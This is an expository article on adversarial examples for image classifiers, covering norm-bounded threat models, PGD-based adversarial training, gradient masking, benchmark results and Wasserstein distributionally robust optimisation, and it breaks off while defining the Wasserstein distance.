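# Wasserstein distributionally robust training as a defence against adversarial examples, and its relation to adversarial training and patch attacks

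## Adversarial examples and the ways to limit an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can be enough. One family of defences trains the model against the worst data that a limited attacker could produce. Adversarial training, the best known of these, gives the attacker the same limit for every image. Wasserstein distributionally robust training instead limits the average change across the data, measured by a quantity based on the Wasserstein distance. The attacks that each method protects against depend on the kind of attacker it assumes.

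### Ordinary training

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of labels. For an image, the input x is a list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. The function's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, written together as θ. A neural network has its parameters arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the network returns the most probable one.

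The loss L(θ; x, y) measures how wrong a prediction is, where y is the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimise the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

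The search relies on gradients. The gradient of a function lists its slope with respect to each variable, and so gives the direction in which the function rises fastest. A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on a few examples, moves θ a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. An attacker can instead keep θ fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image so that the loss goes up.

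### The first findings

Attacks on classifiers are older than the current interest in neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by altering the text of emails. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade classifiers. They mainly attacked a malicious-PDF detector that counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got a malicious file past a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker who did not know the trained model and built a substitute from 100 files did only slightly worse. The same method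 made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7", although the altered digit looked little like a 7.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This is hard to solve exactly, but even with an approximation they found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network, each hard to distinguish visually from the original. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

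Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, made adversarial examples for one, and enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.05, an average pixel contributes only 0.005, but all of them together contribute 3.9. Random shifts mostly cancel, which is consistent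 with random noise being a weak attack. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their one-step attack raised a network's error rate on digits from about 1% to 89.4%. In another example, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

### Measuring the size of a change

These papers measured the size of a change to an image in different ways. The change can be written as a list of differences, one per pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest difference, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the differences, again ignoring signs. Researchers also speak of ℓ0, the number of pixels that differ, although it is not strictly a norm.

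Take an image of three pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), and three ways to alter it:

| Altered image | Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Pixels changed (ℓ0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 3 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.1, 0, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

All three changes have the same ℓ1 size. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows the one that alters every pixel slightly but rules out the one that alters only a single pixel. The choice of norm therefore favours one style of attack over another.

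The set of all images within a given distance of the original is called a norm ball. Under ℓ∞ it is a box centred on the original. Current work on photographs uses very small boxes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, which lets each colour value change by at most four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Real attackers have no particular reason to respect norm limits. Serban and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that norm limits match real threats poorly but defend them as a test. A model that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, though passing the test does not show that it would withstand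 them.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as a defence

A norm limit is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A threat model should also state the attacker's goal, because forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

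Under white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. Under black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, but can still train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the original. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but the reverse does not follow, and nobody should expect the workings of a defence to stay secret.

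An empirical defence has survived the attacks people have tried on it. A certified defence has a certificate, which is a proved bound on loss or error that holds for every attack in the threat model. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier gets right under attack. Known attacks give an upper bound on it, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right without an attack, which is its clean accuracy, and 55 right under the strongest known attack. Its robust accuracy for the whole threat model is then at most 55%, because a better attack may exist. If a certificate guarantees correct answers on 40 of the images, robust accuracy is at least 40%.

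The gap matters because better attacks have often overturned strong-looking empirical results. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than linear classifiers. Their output was nearly flat in many places, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Once the attack also moved towards regions with many harmless files, it succeeded far more often. Later writers called this effect gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven defences, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, report that such attacks defeated a group of defences shortly after a leading conference had accepted them.

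Most defences against adversarial examples still lack a proof that they work. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes many advances against attacks on machine learning as empirical and limited, adopted because they appear to work in practice. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models, researchers usually report two numbers for a new robust image model, its clean accuracy and its accuracy under a standard set of attacks.

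One early method of obtaining a certificate used the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If that constant is small enough, no small change to an image can change the label the network assigns. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant for a large image network by multiplying bounds for the separate layers. Their bounds for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is about 790,000. This is too loose to rule out adversarial examples, but it does not show that they exist either, since the true constant may be far lower.

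### Training as a minimax problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they come. Minimax training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the rules allow. Let a be the attacker's plan, a rule that replaces each image x with an altered image a(x) and leaves the correct label y alone, and let A be the set of plans that the threat model permits. The plan may also be random, sending the same image to different places with different probabilities. The problem is then

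$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\theta;\ a(x),\ y)\,\big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the data and over any randomness in the plan. The order of the two operations matters: the attacker picks a plan after seeing θ, so the formula has white-box access built into it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald and use one to describe both attacks and defences. Every attack algorithm tries to solve the inner maximisation, and training is the outer minimisation. If θ makes the worst-case loss small, the loss is guaranteed to be small under every plan in A, including those nobody has thought of. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but for neural networks researchers usually approximate it with one gradient step (the fast gradient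 sign method) or several (projected gradient descent). The guarantee then doesn't cover attacks that the approximation missed.

### Three ways to limit the attacker

Everything now depends on A. The commonest choice is a per-input budget ε, which limits the change to each image separately; the literature calls this a pointwise threat model. Each image then has its own worst case, independent of the others, so the attacker can solve the problem one image at a time. The maximum moves inside the average, and the objective takes the form that Mądry and colleagues use:

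$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\ x + r,\ y)\Big]$$

A dataset-wide budget limits the average change over all images, so the attacker can change some images more than others. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and their nearest misclassified neighbours lie at distances 0.02, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.60. With a per-input budget of 0.1, the attacker can fool the classifier on only the first two. A dataset-wide budget of 0.1 allows a total change of 0.4 across the four images. Fooling the classifier on the first three takes 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is too little for the fourth. Any attack within the per-input budget is also within a dataset-wide budget of the same size, but the reverse is not true. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe this distributional threat model as strictly stronger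 because the attacker can use less of the budget on images close to the boundary between labels and more on images further away.

An attacker can also be limited in which pixels they may change. The standard example is the adversarial patch, a printed sticker that makes a classifier ignore the rest of the scene. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and the attacker may set every pixel inside it to any value. The ℓ∞ size of the change can therefore reach 1, over sixty times the 4/255 that current robust models are trained to withstand. The limit must also specify who chooses the region, because the defender knows where to look only if it is fixed in advance and must otherwise allow for every position the attacker could choose.

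A threat model specifies how the attacker's budget applies and, separately, which pixels it covers. For example, an attacker who can change only the lower left corner of each image might have a limit of 8/255 on every pixel there or an average budget across the dataset. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) combines an average budget with a small fixed region by setting the cost of any change outside the region to infinity.

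### Hard limits, prices and the shape of the loss

How well anyone can solve the inner maximisation depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the altered image. The loss is smooth if its gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change. Many networks fail this condition because they use the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero.

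A function is strongly concave if it curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, like an upside-down bowl. It has a single peak, and small steps along the gradient reach it from any starting point. A neural network's loss does not normally have this shape as a function of the pixels, so an attacker who follows the gradient may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

A Lagrangian penalty can replace a hard limit on the attacker. The attacker may then change the input by any amount, but maximises the loss minus γ times a measure of the change's size. It stops when a further change would increase the penalty more than the loss. A higher γ makes the attacker weaker.

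With a smooth loss and a high enough penalty weight, the penalty can also turn the attacker's objective into an upturned bowl with a single peak. For example, the loss could be sin z, which has infinitely many peaks, where z is a single pixel that starts at 0 and, for simplicity, may take any value. Subtracting z², a penalty on squared distance with a weight of 1, gives a strongly concave function with one peak, at about z = 0.45. If the weight is only 0.1, a second, lower peak appears near z = −3.8, where a local search could get stuck. The higher weight makes the attacker's best move easy to find, but it also stops the attacker at 0.45, well short of the loss's nearest maximum, at about 1.57.

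## Adversarial training with a separate budget for each input

Adversarial training with a separate budget for each input became standard through the work of Mądry and colleagues, but two 2015 papers had already stated its objective. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) trained a classifier to lower its error while an attacker altered every data point to raise it. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham and colleagues, 2015) reached much the same procedure from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst values of an uncertain quantity. Both papers used one-step approximations of the attacker's problem. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger, multi-step attack and restarted it from many random points around the same image. The restarts reached distinct peaks with similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that a local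 search comes close to the true maximum.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b, where w lists the weights, b is a constant and w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A change r to the image adds y(w·r) to the margin, so the attacker wants w·r to be as large as possible in the wrong direction. The most that w·r can reach with a change of size 1 is called the dual norm of the weights:

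$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|r\|\le 1} w\cdot r$$

A budget of ε therefore lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖∗, provided that the attack keeps every pixel in its valid range. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Take weights (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.6 and an image (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) whose label is +1. The margin is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can do the following:

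| Limit on the change | Dual norm of w | Worst change | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3.5 | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.15 |
| ℓ2 | 2.29 | (−0.087, +0.044, −0.022) | 0.27 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

Under ℓ∞ this certifies the prediction for any ε below 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.143.

Logistic regression trains such a classifier with the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the example, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.62. Because the loss always falls as the margin grows, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with ε‖w‖∗ subtracted from every margin. This discourages large weights unless they increase the margin by more than they increase ε‖w‖∗.

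### From one gradient step to many

Neural networks have no such formula. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear inside the small ℓ∞ box around the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small change r raises the loss by about g·r, so the best move is the same as before, a full shift of every pixel in the direction of its slope:

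$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

With pixels (0.2, 0.5, 0.95), a gradient of (0.4, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, this gives (0.3, 0.4, 1.05). Clipping to the valid range reduces the last pixel to 1. The linear approximation then predicts a rise in loss of 0.051. The real rise may be much smaller, because the gradient can change across the box.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps than FGSM and recomputes the gradient after each one. It usually starts at a random point in the box, moves every pixel by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has left the box or the valid range, and repeats. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and the random start puts it at 0.53. If the slope is positive, the first step takes the pixel to 0.57 and the second to 0.61, which clipping reduces to 0.60. If the slope has turned negative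 by then, the third step brings the pixel back to 0.56, a correction FGSM can't make because it computes the gradient only once.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, under ℓ∞, clipping to the two limits in either order gives the nearest permitted image. Under ℓ2, neither order is guaranteed to do so.

### One training step

Most of the published results concern CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A common setting is ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and seven or ten PGD steps. One step of training then runs as follows:

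1. Draw a batch of labelled images, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and run PGD on each image.
3. Compute the average loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and use the gradient of that loss to update θ, as in ordinary training.

Ten PGD steps need ten gradient computations and the final update needs one more, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

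The fourth step looks suspicious, because the worst-case image depends on θ and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, explains why the shortcut can be valid. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single change r* maximises it, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x+r,\,y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta;\,x+r^*,\,y)$$

where the right-hand side treats r* as a constant. For a simple case, let the loss be θr − r²/2, where θ and r are single numbers and r has no limit. At θ = 3 the attacker does best with r = 3 and gets a loss of 4.5. If θ rises to 3.1, the best reply is r = 3.1, which gives 4.805. An attacker who stayed at r = 3 would get 4.8. The adjustment accounts for only 0.005 of the increase, and its share vanishes as the change in θ gets smaller, because the loss is flat in r at its peak.

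But PGD doesn't always find the peak. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then no longer strictly applies, although training seems to work well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example in which training could fail. The loss is max(θr, 0)², with r between −1 and 1, and θ starts at 1. The worst case is r = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 2, so training would reduce θ. But the loss is also flat at r = 0. If the attack stops there, the gradient with respect to θ is zero and training leaves θ unchanged.

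Even when an attack finds the worst possible change to an input, a training step against it can increase the worst-case loss if other changes are equally bad. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the version of Danskin's theorem that Mądry and colleagues had used. The same problem occurs with two parameters that both start at 0 if attack A causes a loss of 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂ and attack B a loss of 1 + θ₁ − θ₂. Both losses start at 1. A small step against A's gradient moves the parameters to (−0.1, −0.2), which reduces A's loss to 0.5 but raises B's, and therefore the worst-case loss, to 1.1. A smaller step would also have raised the worst-case loss, but lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced both losses.

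Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients from several attacks to find a direction that works against all of them. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales intermediate values, and they say current theory can't explain why. The flaw in the theory therefore seems to have only a modest practical effect.

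### The first results

Mądry and colleagues reported their main results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, their MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% of images under the strongest white-box attack they tried, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 random starts. Because the digits are nearly black and white, thresholding pixel values removes much of even a change this large, and the network had learned filters that do this.

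CIFAR-10 was harder, and with a limit of 8/255 their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Network size mattered on both datasets, because a network needs a more complicated boundary to keep whole boxes of images on the correct side. Some small MNIST networks that could learn ordinary classification learned nothing useful under PGD training.

The researchers also trained the large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples instead. It then classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM, compared with 90.3% of clean images, but none under PGD. The adversarial examples still existed, but training had made the gradient at the original image a poor guide to where they were.

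### Gradient masking and standard tests

This is gradient masking, which had already made neural networks look hard to evade in the early malware experiments. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Some of these defences used operations without a useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The attackers kept the rounding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences where they found no masking.

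They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attacker with no limit sometimes fails. A defence that shows these signs has probably stopped the attack algorithm from working without making the classifier more robust.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made such failures harder to miss. It combines four white-box and black-box attacks, with no settings for the tester to tune, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. One of its loss functions uses a ratio: the correct label's score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This defeats a simple form of masking. If the correct label scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, but makes the cross-entropy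 so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it and its gradient to zero, so PGD on the cross-entropy would have no gradient to follow.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare published models and excludes kinds of defence that mainly hinder gradient-based attacks. Its maintainers value attacks designed for a particular defence, but consider them too slow and too varied for a standard test. The leaderboard's table from late 2020 shows why the field needed a standard test, since four published defences had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to their original claim.

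### The trade-off with clean accuracy

The same table lists TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. They split the errors under attack into two parts. Natural errors are images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and boundary errors are images that it gets right until someone attacks them. TRADES gives each part its own term. As Bai and colleagues write it, with f(x) for the network's output, the objective is

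$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's outputs on the altered and clean images, whether or not the clean output is correct. A higher β makes the network more stable but usually less accurate on clean images.

On RobustBench, the network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.9% of clean images, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 43.1%. A TRADES network of the same architecture misclassifies 15.1% of clean images and another 31.8% under attack. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower, and its robust accuracy is nine points higher.

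Some of this loss in accuracy may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues construct a problem where one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Together, the weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but an attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget can reverse all of their correlations. They prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Whether photographs have features like these has to be tested empirically.

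Robust models lose clean accuracy in practice. *VanillaBench* compares them with ordinary models of the same architecture and finds an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The loss varies between designs, and one robust ImageNet model has slightly higher clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart.

### Current results and what they cost

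The best RobustBench model on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The best on ImageNet has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at the smaller limit of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports these figures from the leaderboard, whose newest model dates from 2024. Papers since then have mostly compared methods on smaller networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, several recent methods reach an accuracy of only around 50% on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network under the hardest attack.

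Much of the progress since 2017 has come from more data and larger networks. One group submitted several models to the late-2020 RobustBench table, which allows a fairly clean comparison of the two. Their largest network, WideResNet-70-16, had a robust accuracy of 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with extra images. A WideResNet-28-10, with roughly a seventh as many parameters, reached 62.76% with extra images. The extra images therefore improved that group's robust accuracy more than the larger network did.

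Later work replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images. Wang and colleagues trained on images from a diffusion model and reached 70.69% in 2023, the highest score among the ten models tested in *Auto-ART* (2026). Synthetic data also helps small networks. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50% in a later RobustBench table, partly reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. The same architecture reaches 46.95% with ten-step PGD training in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The training recipes differ in other ways too, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

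The two current records use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after adversarial training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average, which blocks small variations. This could mask gradients, so the researchers designed an attack that tries to avoid the blocked values. On a small network, the new attack did more damage than plain PGD, but most of MeanSparse's benefit remained. Any overstatement of the CIFAR-10 record would be limited, because the network already scored 73.71% before MeanSparse was applied.

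Adversarial training can be made faster at moderate budgets. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used a single gradient step from a random start to train a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes. The network classified 45% of images correctly under PGD and 43.21% under AutoAttack. An earlier shortcut, free adversarial training, uses each gradient computation to update both the pixels and the parameters, and had needed ten hours. But shortcuts can fail at larger budgets. In the 2025 comparison, free adversarial training scored 40.23% at 8/255, about seven points below ten-step PGD training, and 0% at 16/255, where PGD training scored 22.29%.

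Scaling up training is unlikely to close the remaining gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Robustness Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues measured how CIFAR-10 robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They predict that robustness will level off at around 90%, and think it impractical to improve it much through scale alone. They estimate that human performance would also level off near 90%, because some attacks within the 8/255 limit change these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits.

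### What the method leaves unproved

The CIFAR-10 record of 75.28% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and PGD training does not certify robustness for any image. A network that resists the attack on its training images may not resist it on new ones.

The attacker in training also maximises the wrong quantity. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises have not produced enough robustness. One problem is that the altered image with the highest cross-entropy is not always misclassified. Suppose one altered image gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 and the other two labels 0.30 and 0.25, while another gives the correct label 0.48 and the others 0.50 and 0.02. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first image, because its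 loss is 0.80 compared with 0.73, but only the second is misclassified.

The training objective also gives no guarantee against attacks outside its budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* tested two ImageNet models, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and the other against attacks limited by a measure of perceptual similarity. Both had 0% robust accuracy under an ℓ1 attack that changes each colour value by less than 0.01 on average. Patch attacks and attacks with a dataset-wide budget also exceed the limit used in training. Bai and colleagues show that the per-input objective is a special case of a Wasserstein problem, in which the distance between two datasets depends on the largest change to any image instead of the average.

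## Distributionally robust optimisation and the Wasserstein ball

An attacker who alters images also alters the distribution of the data that the classifier receives. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) states the training problem in those terms, with the attacker choosing a whole distribution. Let P be the distribution of the training data, which gives each of the n labelled examples a weight of 1/n. The attacker may replace P with any distribution Q from a set 𝒰, called the ambiguity set:

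$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta;\,x,\,y)\big]$$

If 𝒰 contains only P, this is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution, the attacker puts all the weight on the worst input, so the average loss under P no longer matters.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In most work since then, the "attacker" has represented ignorance of the true distribution, and the decision should perform well whichever distribution is the true one. The mathematics is the same for a real attacker, but a set that describes sampling error well may be a poor description of someone who edits images. The main kinds of ambiguity set differ in which changes the attacker can make to the data.

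### Keeping the averages fixed

Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains every distribution with a given mean, variance or other average. Suppose a pixel is 0.4 in half the images and 0.6 in the other half, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.01. A set that fixes only the mean also contains a distribution in which the pixel is black in half the images and white in the other half. Fixing the variance as well excludes that distribution, but still allows one in which the pixel is black in 2% of images, white in 2% and 0.5 in the rest.

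A moment set therefore lets the attacker move data almost anywhere, as long as the averages meet the set's constraints. More data doesn't solve this. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) point out in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* that such a set does not shrink to a single distribution as the number of training examples grows. One remedy is to use a ball, which contains every distribution whose distance from P is at most a radius the analyst chooses.

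### Changing the weights

An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P by comparing the weights that they give to the same example. If P gives example i the weight pᵢ and Q gives it qᵢ, then

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. In a ball of this kind, as *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) explains, the attacker reweights the losses of the existing data.

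For example, four training examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 have an average loss of 0.5. Within a χ² radius of 0.25, the attacker's best weights are about 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.46, which raise the average loss to 0.76. Training against this attacker gives the hardest examples more influence on the classifier. But no choice of weights can raise the average above 1.4, the loss on the worst example already in the dataset.

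The effect is even weaker if the loss records only whether a prediction is wrong. With the same radius, an error rate of 10% becomes 25%, because the attacker gives the misclassified examples two and a half times their usual weight. An error rate of 0% stays at 0%. Lowering a classifier's ordinary error never raises its worst-case error, so minimising one minimises the other.

Group DRO applies the same idea to groups that the analyst defines in advance, such as photographs from different hospitals. The attacker chooses how much weight each group gets, so the worst case is the group with the highest average loss. If two groups have average losses of 0.2 and 0.9, training focuses on the second group until its loss falls below the first's, or until neither loss can be reduced without raising the other. This helps when the mixture of groups changes after training, but the attacker still cannot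 alter the images themselves.

To see why these balls contain no adversarial examples, suppose that the attacker gives an altered image a weight of 0.01. If P gave that image a weight of 0.0001, it would add about 1 to the χ² divergence. At a weight of 0.000001 it would add about 100, and the amount grows without limit as the weight under P approaches zero. The altered image is not in the dataset, so its weight under P is exactly zero, the divergence is infinite, and no ball of finite radius can include it. A classifier that gets every training image right therefore has a worst-case error of zero over any such ball, even if each image has an adversarial example very close to it.

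This argument needs f to grow faster than linearly, as it does in both examples above. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of an f-divergence, but notes that ambiguity sets don't require it. Kuhn and colleagues list several divergences that don't meet the condition, including total variation, with f(t) = |t − 1|/2. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the attacker can move a tenth of the weight to any image. Moving weight to a barely altered photograph uses as much of the radius as moving it to random noise, so the radius doesn't limit how much an image may change. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) shows that at a large enough radius, which is 1 for total variation, the attacker can put all the weight on whichever inputs have the highest loss.

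Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, conclude that adversarial robustness needs sets of distributions that can include inputs absent from P. The definition of these sets must also account for how far each new input is from an old one.

### Moving the data

If two distributions are pictured as piles of material, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to rearrange one pile into the other. This is why computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance.

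A coupling of P and Q is a plan for the rearrangement. It states how much weight goes from each point z₀ of P to each point z of Q, in such a way that all the weight of P leaves and exactly the weights of Q arrive. Let Π(P, Q) be the set of all couplings and d(z, z₀) the distance between two points. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \left(\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z_0,z)\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z_0)^p\big]\right)^{1/p}$$

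For p = ∞, the Wasserstein distance replaces the average with the largest distance that any probability mass moves, using the coupling that minimises this largest distance.

In a simple example, a dataset contains two one-pixel images with the same label and values of 0.1 and 0.6. An attacker replaces them with 0.2 and 0.9. One coupling sends 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.9, which takes moves of 0.1 and 0.3. The other sends 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.2, which takes moves of 0.8 and 0.4. The first coupling has smaller moves, so the Wasserstein distances are calculated from it. W₁ is the average move, 0.2, W₂ is the square root of the average squared move, about 0.22, and W∞ is the largest move, 0.3.

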